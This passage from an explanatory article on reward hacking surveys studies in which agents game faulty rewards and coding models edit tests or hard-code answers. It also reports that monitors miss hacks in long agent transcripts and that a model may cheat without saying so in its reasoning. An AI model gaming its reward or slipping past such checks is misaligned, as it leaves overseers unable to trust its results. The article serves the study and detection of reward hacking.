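| Delivers 20% of the time, otherwise hits a pedestrian after nine checkpoints | 29.6 | 18.4 minutes | 20% |
| Goes back and forth for 40 minutes, then delivers | 90 | 60 minutes | 100% |

The return rises throughout, while the delivery rate reveals a problem at the second stage and only the run length reveals one at the third. A sudden drop in run length can also indicate that an agent has learned to quit. None of the three figures identifies the cause, so someone still has to watch a few runs. The measure of success must be independent of the reward, or the agent can inflate both in the same way.

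### Sudden falls in true performance

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study, reports that true performance sometimes collapsed with little warning. The researchers wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, a video game and insulin dosing. They used these functions to train neural networks of different sizes, then scored the networks with a separate "true" reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly.

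In one traffic task, the program controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so it never finished its journey, but the average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down.

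The count of five depends on how one makes an agent more capable and on what counts as the true reward. In the video game, one reward function caused no trouble as networks grew but lowered the true reward when training lasted longer. The larger insulin programs reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the patient's expected expense, though many patients might disagree that it was a failure.

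They also tried to detect bad policies without knowing the true reward, by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted one. They scored each detector by the chance that it gives a random bad policy a higher anomaly score than a random good one, where guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Unusual behaviour can be an improvement, so a difference from the trusted policy is only a reason to look more closely.

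Later evidence from language models doesn't show a simple rise in cheating with capability. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025, revised May 2026) gave ten models programming problems whose tests they could edit. It found no significant overall trend by release date, and Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable. But the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the cheating may have moved to harder tasks. That would fit the wide range of cheating rates among current agents on CheatBench. The abrupt falls of 2022 therefore don't predict what a new model will do, but they are a reason to repeat checks on each one.

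### Looking for cheating in transcripts

After training, developers can ask a second model to read what an agent did and flag reward hacking. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six inexpensive models on about 5,000 responses and transcripts from six public datasets. They don't report the overall proportion of hacks caught, so the fourth column gives estimates based on the accuracy and false-alarm rate. These estimates assume that half the examples were hacks, since the datasets are roughly balanced.

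| Detector | False alarms | Accuracy | Hacks caught (estimate) | Accuracy on multi-turn tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 93.4% | 89% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 93.1% | 90% | 80.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 86.1% | 78% | 76.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 89.9% | 86% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 9.4% | 91.7% | 93% | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 75.3% | 86% | 83.0% |

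Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when cheating is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs are hacks, the Gemini detector would flag about 89 of them along with 218 honest runs, so about seven in ten flagged runs would be honest. GPT-5 Nano would flag about 3,500 honest runs.

Detectors also miss more hacks in transcripts with many turns and tool use, the kind that matters most for agents. On the two datasets of such transcripts, the four strongest detectors that covered all the data caught 25 to 28 percentage points fewer hacks than on the rest. Those datasets differ in other ways too, so length and tool use may not fully explain the gap. The true gap could be larger, because Quan and colleagues left out 153 transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens. Judging by the published counts, all of these came from one dataset of agent runs and made up more than a quarter of it.

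Training a detector on examples doesn't reliably help. When a small model was trained on five of the six datasets and tested on the one left out, it improved in five of the six cases but got much worse in the other. Hiding the agent's written reasoning made one detector more accurate and another less accurate.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) created one of the two difficult datasets for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. It has 517 artificial coding transcripts, which average 26 turns, and 268 of them contain hacks. Their best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. They call this score a detection rate, but it is the average of two F1 scores, which account for both missed hacks and false alarms. Because the dataset is split almost evenly, tossing a coin would score about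 50%.

That is hard to reconcile with the RH-Detect results. Even if the much smaller GPT-5 Nano made no mistakes on the other tool-use dataset there, it must have labelled at least 69% of the same transcripts correctly. The two studies gave their detectors different instructions, which may explain much of the gap. Developers should therefore test a detector with the exact prompt and kind of transcript they will use it with.

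Hidden tests are a less demanding way to check code. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem and flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Among Claude's 145 solutions to well-posed problems, this check flagged one hard-coded answer, three partial solutions that relied on a rule of thumb, and two honest attempts with mistakes. It missed three other partial solutions that passed every test. It also missed two hard-coded answers that failed even the visible tests, though such answers earn no reward.

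AI judges did better on the same kind of problem. Two of the seven tested made no mistakes on well-posed problems. But the whole comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and people mainly reviewed solutions that an automatic check had flagged, so a hack that fooled every check would not appear in the figures.

A model may cheat without writing that it intends to. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes measuring how much reasoning the model needs to reach a passing answer. The method cuts the written reasoning short at several points and asks for an answer each time. If the answer passes after very little reasoning on a hard problem, the model may have used a shortcut. It may also have remembered the answer or found the problem easy, so an early pass is only a reason to investigate.

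### Why no short list of runs can prove a reward function safe

All of these checks look for particular reversals. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be sure there are none. They call the reward function used in training a *proxy*, and say it is *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. This is a preference reversal between policies rather than between single runs.

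Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1 point, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the proxy is safe. Any set with a higher proxy score than another includes at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for a missing kitchen.

The proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the bedroom earns 1 point under the proxy and is worth 1 point to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine days out of ten, earns 0.9 under the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner. The proxy therefore gives a higher score to the worse policy.

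Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable in only three cases: it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, it gives every policy the same return, or the true reward gives every policy the same return. Mixing actions in different proportions can expose any difference between the two rewards in the relative value of outcomes. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem.

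Safe proxies that simplify the true reward can exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem on this point by adding a condition that rules out sets with too little variety. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that ranks one above the other either matches the true reward's ranking or reverses it.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Its definition is also very strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if it only slightly reverses the ranking of two policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy may therefore never cause harm in practice.

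*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It takes a reference policy, such as the one already in use, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable only if its best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the delivery company's current robots arrive after 20 minutes, the original rule is hackable, because its best policy delivers every parcel 40 minutes late. The last rule is not hackable as long as a robot can make the trip without hitting anyone, because its best policy is then to deliver the parcel promptly.
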